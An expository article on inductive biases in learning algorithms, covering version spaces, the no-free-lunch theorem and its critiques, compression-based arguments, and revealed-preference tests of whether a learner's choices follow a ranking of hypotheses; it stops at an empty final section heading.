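# Inductive biases of learning algorithms and the outcomes they privilege

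## What an inductive bias is

In machine learning, an inductive bias is whatever makes a learning algorithm choose one hypothesis over others that fit the training data equally well. Every algorithm that predicts unseen cases has one. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that deductive logic alone forces no relationship between seen and unseen data. Any inference from one to the other therefore rests on assumptions about how the data are structured. Designers choose some of these assumptions explicitly. For example, they may require a prediction rule to be a straight line. Others come from the training procedure, and researchers have had to discover them by experiment or proof.

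### Learners, hypotheses and errors

A hypothesis is a function from inputs to outputs. A learner is a rule that takes a training sample (a list of inputs with their correct outputs) and returns a hypothesis. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses the example of mangoes on a market stall. The input is a mango's colour and softness, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the output is 1 for a good mango and 0 for a bad one. The sample consists of mangoes the buyer has already tried. Each hypothesis marks out some region of the unit square as "good". One learner might consider only regions that a straight line cuts off, while another might allow regions of any shape.

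The training error of a hypothesis is the fraction of the training examples that it gets wrong. The buyer cares about the probability that the hypothesis misclassifies a new mango from the same source. Nobody can compute that probability without knowing the source, so practitioners estimate it by keeping some labelled examples out of training and measuring the error on those, which is called the test error. The generalisation gap is the difference between a hypothesis's error on new data and its training error.

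Most learners work with a formula that contains adjustable numbers, called parameters, rather than handling functions directly. Each setting of the parameters yields a hypothesis. A straight line through the mango square needs only a few parameters. In a neural network, the parameters are the weights on the connections between units, and a large network has billions of them.

The usual way to set the weights is gradient descent, which starts from random values and reduces a smooth measure of training error called the loss. At each step the algorithm computes how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The update is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the list of weights, L the loss, ∇L its slope in each weight and η the step size. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples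 at each step, which takes much less computation. Because the starting point and the batches are random, two runs on the same sample can produce different hypotheses. A learner may therefore be either a random or a deterministic rule.

### Eight hypotheses that fit

Suppose the input is three bits, x1, x2 and x3, and the output is one bit. There are eight possible inputs, and a hypothesis assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 hypotheses. Let the training sample be 000→0, 001→0, 010→0, 100→1 and 101→1. It fixes five of the eight outputs and leaves three open, for the inputs 011, 110 and 111. Eight hypotheses agree with every training example:

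| Hypothesis | 011 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 and not x2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 and (x3 or not x2) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x1 and not (x2 and x3) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (x1 and not x2) or (x2 and x3 and not x1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (x1 and not x2) or (x2 and x3) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| either x1 or (x2 and x3), but not both | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x1 or (x2 and x3) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The version space is the set of hypotheses in a class that agree with every training example. Here it contains eight hypotheses, and every column splits four to four, so a vote among them ties on each unseen input. All eight have zero training error, so the sample cannot be used to choose between them.

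Mitchell (1980), in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, introduced the word "bias" for what breaks such ties, which he defined as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the training examples. His candidates, listed in Waters and Honenberger (2025), *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, include factual knowledge of the domain, knowledge of where the training data came from, the intended use of the result, a preference for simplicity and generality, and analogy with earlier learning. Mitchell's argument shows that a learner needs some bias, but not that any given bias helps. Waters and Honenberger note that the version space always contains a hypothesis that is wrong on every new case. If the truth in the example is "x1", that hypothesis is the fifth in the table, and a learner with an unlucky bias would return it.

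Gordon and desJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, widened the definition to any factor that influences the definition or selection of hypotheses, "including consistency with the instances". Under this definition, requiring a perfect fit to the training data is itself a bias, and a designer may relax it. They cite GABIL, a 1992 system that adjusted how closely its hypotheses had to match the training data; a looser match worked better when the data were noisy. The broader definition suits an engineer who is choosing every setting of a system. Mitchell's is more precise for learners that routinely reach zero training error, as large neural networks often do, because fit to the data no longer distinguishes between the candidate hypotheses and something else must explain which one the learner selects.

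Battaglia and colleagues (2018) give a more recent definition, which *On Inductive Biases for Machine Learning in Data Constrained Settings* (2023) adapts: an inductive bias lets a learner prioritise one solution over another independently of the observed data. The bias may be an assumption about how the data arose. Fitting a line by least squares, for example, reflects the assumption that the data are a line plus Gaussian noise. It may instead be an assumption about the solutions themselves, as when a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients favours solutions in which most of them are zero. Mitchell's definition does not require the preference to be independent of the observed data, so it would also admit a learner whose preferences changed from one sample to the next.

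### Statistical bias and social bias

In statistics, bias is a kind of error. Dietterich and Kong define it in *Machine Learning Bias, Statistical Bias, and Statistical Variance of Decision Tree Algorithms* by supposing that we run a learner on many training samples of the same size and average the resulting hypotheses. The statistical bias at an input x is the averaged prediction minus the correct value. If the correct values follow a sine wave and the learner fits straight lines, the average will miss the curves no matter how many samples we use. Variance measures how far individual hypotheses scatter around the average. If the outcomes have no noise, the expected squared error at x is the squared bias plus the variance.

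Dietterich and Kong also measured how inductive bias and statistical bias interact. They ran C4.5, a standard program for learning decision trees (flowcharts of tests, each on a single feature), on an artificial problem with six classes and slanted boundaries between them. With training samples of 200 examples, the trees made an average of 2,834 errors on a fixed set of test points. Of these, 1,788 were due to statistical bias, measured as the number of points that most of the trees got wrong, and 1,046 to variance. They then tightened the inductive bias by requiring at least 25 training examples in each leaf, which rules out large trees. Statistical bias rose to 4,281 and variance fell to 195. On another problem, with boundaries that an ordinary decision tree can express exactly, C4.5 had no statistical bias and averaged 17 errors. So statistical bias depends on the problem and the sample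 size as well as the learner, whereas inductive bias is a property of the learner alone.

Social bias concerns the treatment of people. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US standards agency NIST, describes its systemic form as institutional practices that favour some social groups and disadvantage others, with or without conscious prejudice. Such practices leave traces in datasets, and models trained on that data can reproduce them. Waters and Honenberger relate inductive and discriminatory bias through the idea of a broken symmetry, which is unequal treatment of hypotheses in one case and of people in the other. An inductive bias can lead to a discriminatory one. When two hypotheses have the same training error but treat some group of applicants differently, the learner's inductive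 bias determines which treatment the group gets. But a preference for short formulas is not unfair in itself, and removing unfairness from a system does not remove its inductive bias.

### Restriction, preference and search

An instruction to minimise training error leaves a learner with two gaps, as Sterkenburg and colleagues explain: which hypotheses to consider, and how to choose among those that do equally well. A restriction bias fills the first gap by ruling some hypotheses out altogether. A preference bias fills the second by ranking or weighting hypotheses without excluding any. (Dietterich and Kong's terms are absolute and relative bias, and many textbooks say "language bias" for restriction.)

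Suppose the learner in the three-bit example can return only conjunctions, which are inputs or negated inputs joined by "and". Each input can appear plain, negated or not at all, so there are 27 conjunctions. Two of them fit the sample, "x1" and "x1 and not x2". Both give 0 on 011, so the restriction alone determines the output for that input. They disagree on 110 and 111. If the learner also prefers conjunctions with fewer terms, it returns "x1", which gives 1 on both. The restriction and the preference together determine the output for every input outside the sample.

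The restriction is risky because if the next example were 011→1, no conjunction would fit and the version space would be empty. *The Bias Involved in Version-Space Learning*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, similarly notes that one misclassified example can disrupt an entire system that predicts which articles a user will read. A learner that allowed all 256 functions but preferred short formulas would fit the new example by switching to "x1 or (x2 and x3)".

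For such reasons, Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls restriction biases unnecessary and arguably undesirable. His running example fits a curve with a high-degree polynomial, w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + …, and adds to the training loss a penalty γʲwⱼ² for each coefficient, with γ greater than 1. Such a penalty is a regulariser, a term that assigns a penalty to each parameter setting, which the learner trades off against training error. Because the penalty grows with the power j, the learner uses high powers only when low ones fit badly, so it fits a straight line to data that lie on one. Wilson compared a penalised polynomial of degree 15 with an unpenalised one and with a quadratic, on three problems of differing complexity. The penalised version did as well as or better than both at every sample size. This result supports the preference for low powers on problems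 that suit it, but a target built mainly from high powers would take more data to find under the same penalty.

Researchers disagree about how much the hard limits matter in practice. In an exchange about language models and linguistics, Rawski and Heinz objected that every learner has a fixed class of computable hypotheses, and so operates under a hard constraint. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) replies that in large neural networks the hard limits matter less than the soft constraints that operate within them. Both positions can be right, because a network's hypothesis class has limits, but they exclude few of the hypotheses in contention.

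Search bias is the effect of the order in which a learner considers hypotheses. Take the learner restricted to conjunctions again, now with no stated preference for short ones. It could start from the exact description of the first positive example, 100, which is "x1 and not x2 and not x3", and drop a term only when another positive example contradicts it. The example 101→1 removes "not x3", and the learner stops at "x1 and not x2", which fits the whole sample. It could instead start from the conjunction with no terms, which gives 1 everywhere, and add terms until the negative examples come out as 0. Adding "x1" is enough, so it stops there. The class and the sample are the same in both searches, but the resulting hypotheses differ on two of the three unseen inputs.

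Course materials often treat search bias and preference bias as the same thing. In lecture notes on decision trees, Riddle (1999) attributes the entire bias of the tree-learning program ID3 to its search order, from simple hypotheses to complex ones, and classifies this as preference bias. *Decision Tree Learning*, another set of notes, uses the two terms as synonyms. Combining them is harmless when a search visits hypotheses from most to least preferred. Poole and Mackworth distinguish them because a program that builds one tree from the top down may prefer small trees and still return a tree that depends on its search strategy.

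Gordon and desJardins formalised the difference. In their framework, a procedural bias consists of a set of operators that lead from one hypothesis to another and a partial ordering that ranks hypotheses from better to worse. The operators need not follow the ordering, since one may lead from a preferred hypothesis to a less preferred one. Removing an operator may also make some hypotheses unreachable. Adding a basic term to the language shortens some hypotheses, which changes how a learner that prefers short hypotheses ranks them. If "x1 and not x2" had a one-word name, the preference for fewer terms would no longer separate the two conjunctions.

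An order-based learner always returns the highest-ranked hypothesis in the version space, under a ranking fixed before the data arrive. A single ranking of all 256 functions would describe such a learner very compactly, because its output on any sample would be the first function on the list that fits. Comparing the choices of a given learner, such as a neural network under gradient descent, across different samples provides a formal test of whether it follows a ranking. Whether some order-based learner would be good enough for a given problem is a separate question. A network that returns a different hypothesis on each run follows no single ranking, but an order-based learner might still predict just as well on the same task.

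## Why a learner without a bias cannot generalise

Mitchell's claim that a learner needs some basis for choosing within the version space can be stated exactly. Suppose a learner has no such basis and, in the three-bit example, picks one of the eight fitting hypotheses at random. On each unseen input, half of the eight hypotheses output 0 and half output 1, so the learner is right with probability 1/2, whichever of the eight is the true function. It has therefore learned only the outputs for the five inputs it has seen.

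*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* gives the general count. If there are n possible inputs and k possible labels, and the sample covers m of the inputs, then kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the sample, and at any unseen input each label occurs in exactly 1/k of them. A learner that starts with equal probability on every function therefore ends with probability 1/k on every label at every unseen input. Testing on a held-out set does not help, because even if the learner keeps drawing fitting hypotheses until one does well on that set, the one it keeps is still random on the remaining inputs.

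### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved that all learners, including those with a bias, have the same expected error on unseen inputs when averaged equally over every possible target (the true function). With two labels that error is 1/2, the same as for coin-flipping. He left out inputs in the training sample because a lookup table would get those right.

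The proof is short when the inputs are finite in number and the labels have no noise:

1. Fix which m of the n inputs appear in the sample, and sort the 2ⁿ targets into groups that agree on those m inputs. Each group has 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ members.
2. Within a group, the learner receives the same sample whichever target is true. It therefore returns the same hypothesis h, or draws h from the same distribution if it is a random rule.
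3. At any unseen input, half the targets in the group give 0 and half give 1, so h is wrong for exactly half of them.
4. The average error over the unseen inputs is therefore 1/2 in every group, however we weight those inputs. The same goes for every choice of the m inputs, provided that the choice does not depend on the labels of the unseen ones.

With k labels, the average error on unseen examples is 1 − 1/k. The proof does not require h to fit the training sample, so a learner that gets every training example wrong has the same average as one that gets them all right.

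In the three-bit example, one learner might return "x1", which gives 0, 1, 1 on the unseen inputs 011, 110 and 111. Another might return the fifth hypothesis in the earlier table, which gives 1, 0, 0 on the same inputs. Their errors on the unseen inputs are as follows.

| True outputs at 011, 110, 111 | Error of "x1" | Error of the fifth hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
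| 0, 1, 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The result depends on scoring each answer as either right or wrong. Under quadratic loss, a learner that always answers 1/2 incurs a loss of 1/4 on every unseen input, while one that answers 0 or 1 incurs a loss of 1/2 on average. Wolpert acknowledged in a 1995 working paper that quadratic loss allows distinctions between algorithms before any data arrive.

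The theorem also depends on measuring error only on inputs outside the training sample. In *Some observations concerning Off Training Set (OTS) error*, a note written in 1999, Baxter (2019) objected that this makes the test distribution change with every sample. He showed that with a fixed test distribution, the theorem's assumptions hold only if training and test inputs can never coincide. The objection matters on a small domain. If the eight inputs in our example are equally likely, a learner that fits the sample has an average error of 3/16 over all of them, and one that gets the whole sample wrong has 13/16. The two ways of measuring error give nearly the same result when the domain is large. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) work out a case with 40 yes-or-no features, uniformly distributed inputs and fewer than a million examples,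 where the two differ by at most about one in a million.

### From the theorem to the moral

Wolpert's moral was that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. His best-known illustration is cross-validation, which trains several candidate learners on part of the sample, measures their errors on the rest and keeps the best. Anti-cross-validation keeps the worst. Both are learners, so both have an average error of 1/2, and by this reasoning neither has the better justification. The argument runs:

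1. An equal-weight average over all targets gives every learner the same error on unseen inputs.
2. Before the data arrive, all targets deserve equal weight.
3. One learner is better justified than another only if it has a lower expected error under the weights that the targets deserve.
4. So no learner is better justified than any other.

The theorem establishes the first premise, and most of the dispute has been about the premise of equal weight. Giving all sequences equal weight is a very strong belief, though it may look like the neutral choice for someone who knows nothing. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sequence of one million 1s. Anyone who gives all sequences equal weight must still put even odds on the next element being 0. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz, whom Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite, adds that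 equal weighting over infinite binary sequences amounts to certainty that no program could generate the sequence. The premise therefore already assumes that nothing can be learned.

Wolpert defended the equal weighting of learning situations by arguing that anyone who rejects it must propose other weights, and that as many of the possible weightings favour one learner as favour its rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this argument weights all the weightings equally, which needs the same defence. They also resist his demand that the user of an algorithm first prove that the world suits it, because Wolpert made the claim of equivalence and so must justify the weights behind it. In their view, it is not even clear what a probability over learning situations would measure. If it measures belief, philosophers and statisticians have long given up on the uniform distribution as the neutral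 starting point, and if it measures physical chance, nobody has described the process that generates the situations.

I think that is right about the burden of proof, but it leaves the user without a positive reason to trust any particular learner.

Wolpert takes a milder position in his later paper, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), where he describes the uniform distribution as a tool for proofs and denies advocating it. He still insists that even if the world is non-uniform, no one can work out which learner to use from that fact alone.

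Past experience alone does not remove the need for a bias. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* applies the same counting argument to whole problems. Suppose a learner has seen the complete target function for each of many earlier problems. Every possible function for the next problem is equally compatible with that record, so the learner can use the record only if it already has a bias about how problems resemble one another.

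A weaker theorem needs no premise about how targets are weighted. Suppose the inputs are equally likely and the sample contains at most half of them. At least half of the inputs are then unseen, and the error on those, averaged equally over all targets, is 1/2, so the average error over all inputs is at least 1/4. Some target must be at least as bad as the average. On that target the learner has an expected error of at least 1/4, while a learner that always returns that target has none. The equal-weight average is only a step in the proof. Sterkenburg and Grünwald endorse the conclusion that no learner succeeds on every target where some learner does. The figures depend on how the inputs are distributed. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) points out that the textbook version takes uniform inputs as its worst case, and no longer holds as stated if the inputs are known to concentrate on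 fewer possibilities.

### Rules that take a model as input

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard methods need a model as well as a sample, and become learners only once someone supplies the model. Empirical risk minimisation is the simplest case. Its model is a class of hypotheses F, and it returns the member of F that makes the fewest errors on the sample. The bias is in the choice of F, and the method works with whatever class the user provides.

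Such a method can have a guarantee relative to the best hypothesis in its model. If F is finite and the n examples are independent draws from one source, the expected error of the chosen hypothesis exceeds that of the best member of F by at most √(ln|F| / 2n). This holds for any target. For the 27 conjunctions of the three-bit example and 1,000 examples, the margin is about 0.04. The opposite method, which returns the member of F with the most training errors, comes within the same margin of the worst member. Cross-validation has a similar guarantee relative to the best learner on its list of candidates, and anti-cross-validation tends towards the worst.

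This is compatible with both methods having the same average error over all targets. Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that, under equal weights, the best and worst members of F are both expected to have errors very close to 1/2 when the sample is large enough for the guarantee to be tight. On such targets, maximising training error can beat minimising it, but only slightly, because no member of F does much better than guessing. When F does contain a good predictor, minimising is provably the better method. This undercuts the third premise, since a method can be justified relative to a model without any weighting of targets.

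Wolpert objects that guarantees of this kind average over samples for a fixed target, although in practice the sample is known and the target is not. Applying them to a particular sample requires a prior over targets. This is a good reason not to treat the guarantees as unconditional advice, but it does not show that a method and its opposite are equally good.

The guarantee is useless if F contains every function. With N possible inputs there are 2ᴺ functions, and the margin stays above 1/2 until the sample has about 1.4N examples. So the user must choose a smaller class, and cannot choose it by size alone. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* illustrates this with functions on the numbers 0 to 18, using arithmetic modulo 19. The examples are 4→4, 8→8 and 11→11. The functions x and x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 both fit these examples, but at 0 the first gives 0 and the second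 gives 9. The first belongs to the class a₁x + a₀ and the second to the class x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. Both classes have 361 members, so they have the same guarantee. But the first class does well and the second badly if the true function is x, and the reverse holds if it is the cubic.

A learner that prefers some hypotheses, instead of excluding others, still requires a choice of bias. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) finds that methods which weight hypotheses are also justified only relative to a model. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that neural networks are harder to justify this way. A large network's hypothesis class rules out so little that much of the bias seems to come from stochastic gradient descent, so the method can no longer be cleanly separated from the model.

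### Random targets and real data

Goldblum and colleagues use evidence about data to argue against weighting all targets equally. Their measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. Short programs are scarce, so at most one string in about 500,000 has a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string. An equal-weight average over targets is therefore almost entirely an average over targets without patterns.

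They turn this into a no-free-lunch theorem of their own. Let n labels come uniformly at random from C classes, and let p be a classifier that gives each class a probability. Its cross-entropy, CE(p), is the average of −ln of the probability that it gave the correct label, and an even guess scores ln C. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier satisfies

CE(p) ≥ ln C − (ln 2 / n)(K(p) + 2 log₂K(p) + log₂(1/δ) + c),

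where K(p) is the complexity of the classifier and c a small constant. The reason is that a good classifier compresses the labels: one can store the classifier, plus a short code for the cases where its predictions were poor. Random labels almost never compress, so no classifier much shorter than the data can do well on them. With two classes, a million labels and a classifier of 10,000 bits, the floor is about 0.686, against 0.693 for guessing. Unlike Wolpert's theorem, this one concerns fit to the labels in hand, and a classifier long enough to memorise them escapes it.

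Real datasets look quite different. Goldblum and colleagues compressed a collection of Amazon reviews to 393.2 megabytes, including the decompression program. After randomly shuffling the data, they could compress it only to 836.7 megabytes. The theorems concern labels rather than inputs, so the more relevant finding is that trained networks also compressed the labels of image datasets and of most of the tabular datasets they tried.

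The researchers tested whether one bias could serve unrelated problems by training convolutional networks, which are designed to detect patterns among neighbouring pixels in images, on tables. They turned each row into an image with one pixel per feature, although neighbouring columns have no special relationship. They used seven datasets, including airline delays and advertisement clicks, and balanced the classes so that always predicting the most common class would not help. The nine-layer networks predicted well, and a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits the error on new data by the compressed size of the network, accounted for most of their performance. But the researchers had deliberately made the networks compressible by confining training to between 250 and 2,000 random directions in weight space and rounding the weights. The experiment is therefore good evidence that simple networks suffice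 for these tables, but weaker evidence that ordinary training would find them.

To test language models without training, they generated 100,000 binary sequences of length 100 from versions of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with random weights. They scored each sequence by the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition. Uniformly random sequences averaged 98.36. The three sizes of untrained GPT-2 averaged 98.00, 97.99 and 98.00, and the trained versions averaged 60.81, 48.41 and 46.34. With so many samples, the untrained models' preference for repetition is statistically beyond doubt, but it lowered the average by only about 0.36. Training on text lowered it further by at least a hundred times as much, so on this measure most of the preference was learned.

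### What a preference is worth

Even if every target is compressible, no learner can succeed on all of them. Hilary Putnam gave the basic argument in 1963. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, there is a sequence in which every bit is the opposite of the program's prediction. Generating that sequence takes only the predictor's code and an instruction to flip its output, so the sequence is about as simple as the predictor. The case for a simplicity bias therefore has to rest on which simple targets tend to occur in the world, and Goldblum and colleagues accept that no mathematical proof can establish that.

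Wolpert expresses the dependence as an inner product, the sum over all targets of the learner's performance on each target multiplied by that target's probability. Suppose that in the three-bit example "x1" is the truth with probability 1/2, and the other seven functions share the rest equally. The learner that returns "x1" then has an expected error of 2/7 on the unseen inputs, and the one that returns the fifth hypothesis has 5/7. Both learners favour one outcome equally strongly, so their errors differ only because the first learner's choice better matches the likely targets.

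The theorem does not specify what form a preference should take. An order-based learner averages 1/2 over all targets however it ranks the 256 functions, and so does a learner that uses no ranking. To do better than chance on a given target, a learner has to favour some outcomes over others, but that preference could come from a ranking, a prior, a penalty or incidental features of its search.

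## When a learner's bias is an ordering of hypotheses

Let H be a finite class of hypotheses, and let V(S) be the version space of a sample S. A deterministic learner is order-based if there is a ranking of H, fixed in advance and without ties, such that the learner outputs the highest-ranked member of V(S) whenever V(S) is not empty. Since the ranking does not depend on S, two samples with the same nonempty version space give the same output, so reordering or repeating examples makes no difference.

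Economists have studied the same structure in shoppers and voters. A choice function picks one item from each menu, and *Bounded rationality and limited data sets* (de Clippel and Rozen, 2021) defines a rational one as a function that picks the best item on every menu under a single ordering. For a learner, the menus are the version spaces. *Impossibility of Collective Intelligence* (Muandet, 2022) also treats learning algorithms as choices from menus, but its menus are the hypothesis classes that a designer might offer, with the data held fixed. One of its consistency conditions also applies to version spaces. If the item chosen from a large menu is still available on a smaller one, the rule must choose it again. A learner that satisfies this condition as its sample grows never changes its hypothesis in response to an example that the hypothesis already predicts correctly.

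### The no-cycle test

When a learner returns h from a version space that also contains g, it reveals a preference for h over g. The revealed preferences of an order-based learner cannot form a cycle (h₁ over h₂, h₂ over h₃ and so on back to h₁), because every step goes down the ranking. Conversely, for a finite class, a deterministic learner that picks one hypothesis from each version space is order-based if its revealed preferences contain no cycle. Economists call the absence of cycles the strong axiom of revealed preference. As de Clippel and Rozen explain, the equivalence holds even when only some menus (sets of available options) ever occur. This matters here because the menus are version spaces, and many subsets of H are not the version space of any sample.

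Lahiri (2002), in *A Simple Proof of Suzumura's Extension Theorem for Finite Domains With Applications*, proves that preferences without a cycle always extend to a complete ranking of a finite set. For a learner, the argument goes like this:

1. Some hypothesis has nothing preferred to it. Otherwise we could keep moving from each hypothesis to one preferred to it, and in a finite class we would eventually come back to one we had already visited, which would be a cycle.
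2. Put that hypothesis first, remove it, and repeat with the rest until every hypothesis has a place.
3. Take any version space and the learner's pick h from it. The learner prefers h to every other member, so none of them can have entered the list before h. The pick is therefore the highest-ranked member.

A small example shows how a learner can fail the test. Suppose there are three inputs and three hypotheses:

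| Hypothesis | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A label of 0 on the first input leaves the version space {a, b}, on the second {b, c} and on the third {a, c}. A learner that picks a from the first, b from the second and c from the third prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, so no ranking of the hypotheses describes it. It is still a legitimate learner because it is deterministic, it fits every example, and its choices from these three version spaces never contradict each other on any single pair.

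The problem is easier to see if the learner must also return a hypothesis before any data arrive, when the version space is {a, b, c}. De Clippel and Rozen use the same cycle to show that no choice from all three hypotheses is compatible with the three choices from pairs. Suppose the learner starts with a. If the third input is labeled 0, the learner switches to c even though a predicted that label. Starting with b or c leads to a similar switch on another input.

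Checking pairs of choices for contradictions is not always enough to establish that a learner follows a ranking. *Choice and Market Design* (Alva and Doğan, 2021) shows that a choice rule without direct contradictions follows a transitive ranking if every three items form a menu, or if the union of any two menus is a menu. Version spaces often meet neither condition. If H contains every function from the inputs to {0, 1}, the size of each version space is a power of two, so no menu contains exactly three hypotheses.

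A learner's preferences can form a cycle of three or more hypotheses even when no two of its choices contradict each other. Consider a learner that can return any of the eight functions that label three inputs 0 or 1. It returns (0,0,0) whenever that fits the sample. If its only label is a 1, it returns (1,1,0) when the label is on the first input, (0,1,1) when it is on the second and (1,0,1) when it is on the third. With two labels, at least one of them a 1, it returns the only fitting function that has an even number of 1s. With all three labels, only one function fits. No two of these choices, including the one it makes on the empty sample, rank the same pair of functions in opposite orders. But the learner prefers (1,1,0) to (1,0,1), (1,0,1) to (0,1,1) and (0,1,1) to (1,1,0).

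An experimenter can look for a cycle by training a learner on several samples in turn and checking whether each resulting hypothesis also fits the previous sample, and whether the first hypothesis fits the last sample. If they all do, and the hypotheses are all different, the learner follows no ranking. Showing that a learner does follow a ranking is harder, because a cycle may involve samples that nobody tried.

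Economists can also test whether choices follow a particular kind of ranking. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) surveys a result in which the ranking must respect a partial order given in advance. For a learner, this order could place simpler hypotheses above more complex ones. If the learner picks h when a hypothesis simpler than g is available, then h must outrank both that hypothesis and g, even if g does not fit the sample. The test adds these inferred preferences to the direct ones and again looks for cycles.

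A single cycle in a learner's choices is enough to show that no ranking fits them all, but the learner might still follow a ranking nearly all the time. Houtman and Maks proposed a graded measure of consistency, the size of the largest subset of the observed choices that contains no cycle. Dean and Martin (2009), in *How Consistent are your Choice Data?*, compute it on data from an experiment in which 93 people each made 50 choices about how to split tokens between two accounts. Checking subsets from the largest down is slow, since finding that the best subset has 41 choices takes more than 655 million checks. Dean and Martin turned the search into a standard covering problem and solved the hardest case in under a quarter of a second. The six people whose exact scores had been impractical to compute scored between 35 and 45 out of 50.

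Such a score means little unless it is compared with the score of random choices. On the three version spaces {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}, a learner that flips a coin each time avoids a cycle with probability 3/4, since only two of the eight patterns of choices are cyclic. Even a cyclic pattern scores two out of three. A convincing test of a neural network would need samples whose version spaces overlap so much that random choices usually produce cycles.

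### Rankings, penalties and priors

When two hypotheses fit the data, a ranking shows which one the learner prefers, but not by how much. Similarly, Muandet points out that any strictly increasing rescaling of the score a learner minimises leaves its choices unchanged. Regularisers and priors also show how strong the preference is. The table gives two priors over a, b and c, along with the corresponding penalties, which are the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities.

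| Hypothesis | Rank | Prior P | Penalty from P | Prior Q | Penalty from Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| b | 2 | 0.35 | 1.05 | 0.09 | 2.41 |
| c | 3 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

Both priors put the hypotheses in the same order, so a learner that returns the most probable member of the version space behaves identically under P and Q. Suppose instead that labels may be wrong, and the learner adds 1 to a hypothesis's penalty for every training error. The sample has a 0 on the second input and a 1 on the third. Hypothesis b fits both examples and a gets both wrong. Under P the total penalties are 2.92 for a and 1.05 for b, so the learner returns b. Under Q they are 2.11 for a and 2.41 for b, so it returns a. The order alone cannot determine which hypothesis the learner returns, because the result also depends on how many training errors the prior's preference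 for a can offset.

A prior can also be used to average the hypotheses, by taking a majority vote of their predictions on each input, weighted by prior probability. Under Q the result is a, because a has 90 per cent of the weight. Under P only one hypothesis predicts 1 on each input, and its weight is at most 40 per cent, so the vote gives (0,0,0). No order-based learner on {a, b, c} could return that function, because it is not in the class.

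A regulariser can have ties, so in one respect it may contain less information than a ranking. For example, a penalty on the number of 1s in a function is the same for a, b and c. The cyclic learner therefore minimises this penalty on every sample, although it follows no ranking. Finding a regulariser that a learner minimises does not show that the learner is order-based unless the tie-breaking rule is also fixed in advance.

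### Learners that choose at random

Random learners follow no single ranking, but their probabilities may still have a fixed structure. Suppose a Bayesian learner starts with a prior P and the labels contain no noise. After seeing a sample with version space V, it gives each h in V the posterior probability P(h)/P(V), where P(V) is the total prior probability of V. If it returns a random draw from this posterior, then for any g and h in V with positive prior probability,

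Pr(h | V) / Pr(g | V) = P(h) / P(g).

The term P(V) cancels, so the ratio of two hypotheses' probabilities is the same in every version space that contains both. With the prior P in the table, the learner returns a and b with probabilities 0.40 and 0.35 before any data arrive, and 0.53 and 0.47 when the version space is {a, b}, a ratio of 8 to 7 in both cases. An experimenter can test a random learner by running it many times on several samples and comparing these ratios.

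If the samples include the empty one and every hypothesis has some chance of appearing, a learner that passes the test on all version spaces is a posterior sampler, since its probabilities on the empty sample serve as the prior. Without the empty sample, the ratios must also multiply to 1 around every loop of hypotheses. Suppose the version spaces are {a, b}, {b, c} and {c, a}, and the learner picks a over b, b over c and c over a, each with odds of 2 to 1. No ratio ever changes, because each pair appears in only one version space. But the three ratios multiply to 8, so no prior could produce them.

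A learner can fail the ratio test and still use rankings. For example, a learner might toss a coin before seeing any data to choose between the ranking a, b, c and its reverse. It fails the ratio test because it returns a and b equally often from {a, b} but never returns b from {a, b, c}. After the toss, however, it is order-based. The no-cycle test therefore applies to runs with the same random seed, while the ratio test compares frequencies across seeds.

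A posterior sampler can work by drawing a random ranking of hypotheses. It gives each hypothesis h a random waiting time from an exponential distribution with rate P(h), then ranks the hypotheses from the shortest wait to the longest. The probability that h comes first among the members of V is P(h)/P(V). A learner that draws a new ranking this way before each run therefore has the same output distribution on any sample as a posterior sampler, although it uses a single ranking throughout each run. Whether trained neural networks behave like posterior samplers is an empirical question, discussed below.

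### Preferences that change with the data

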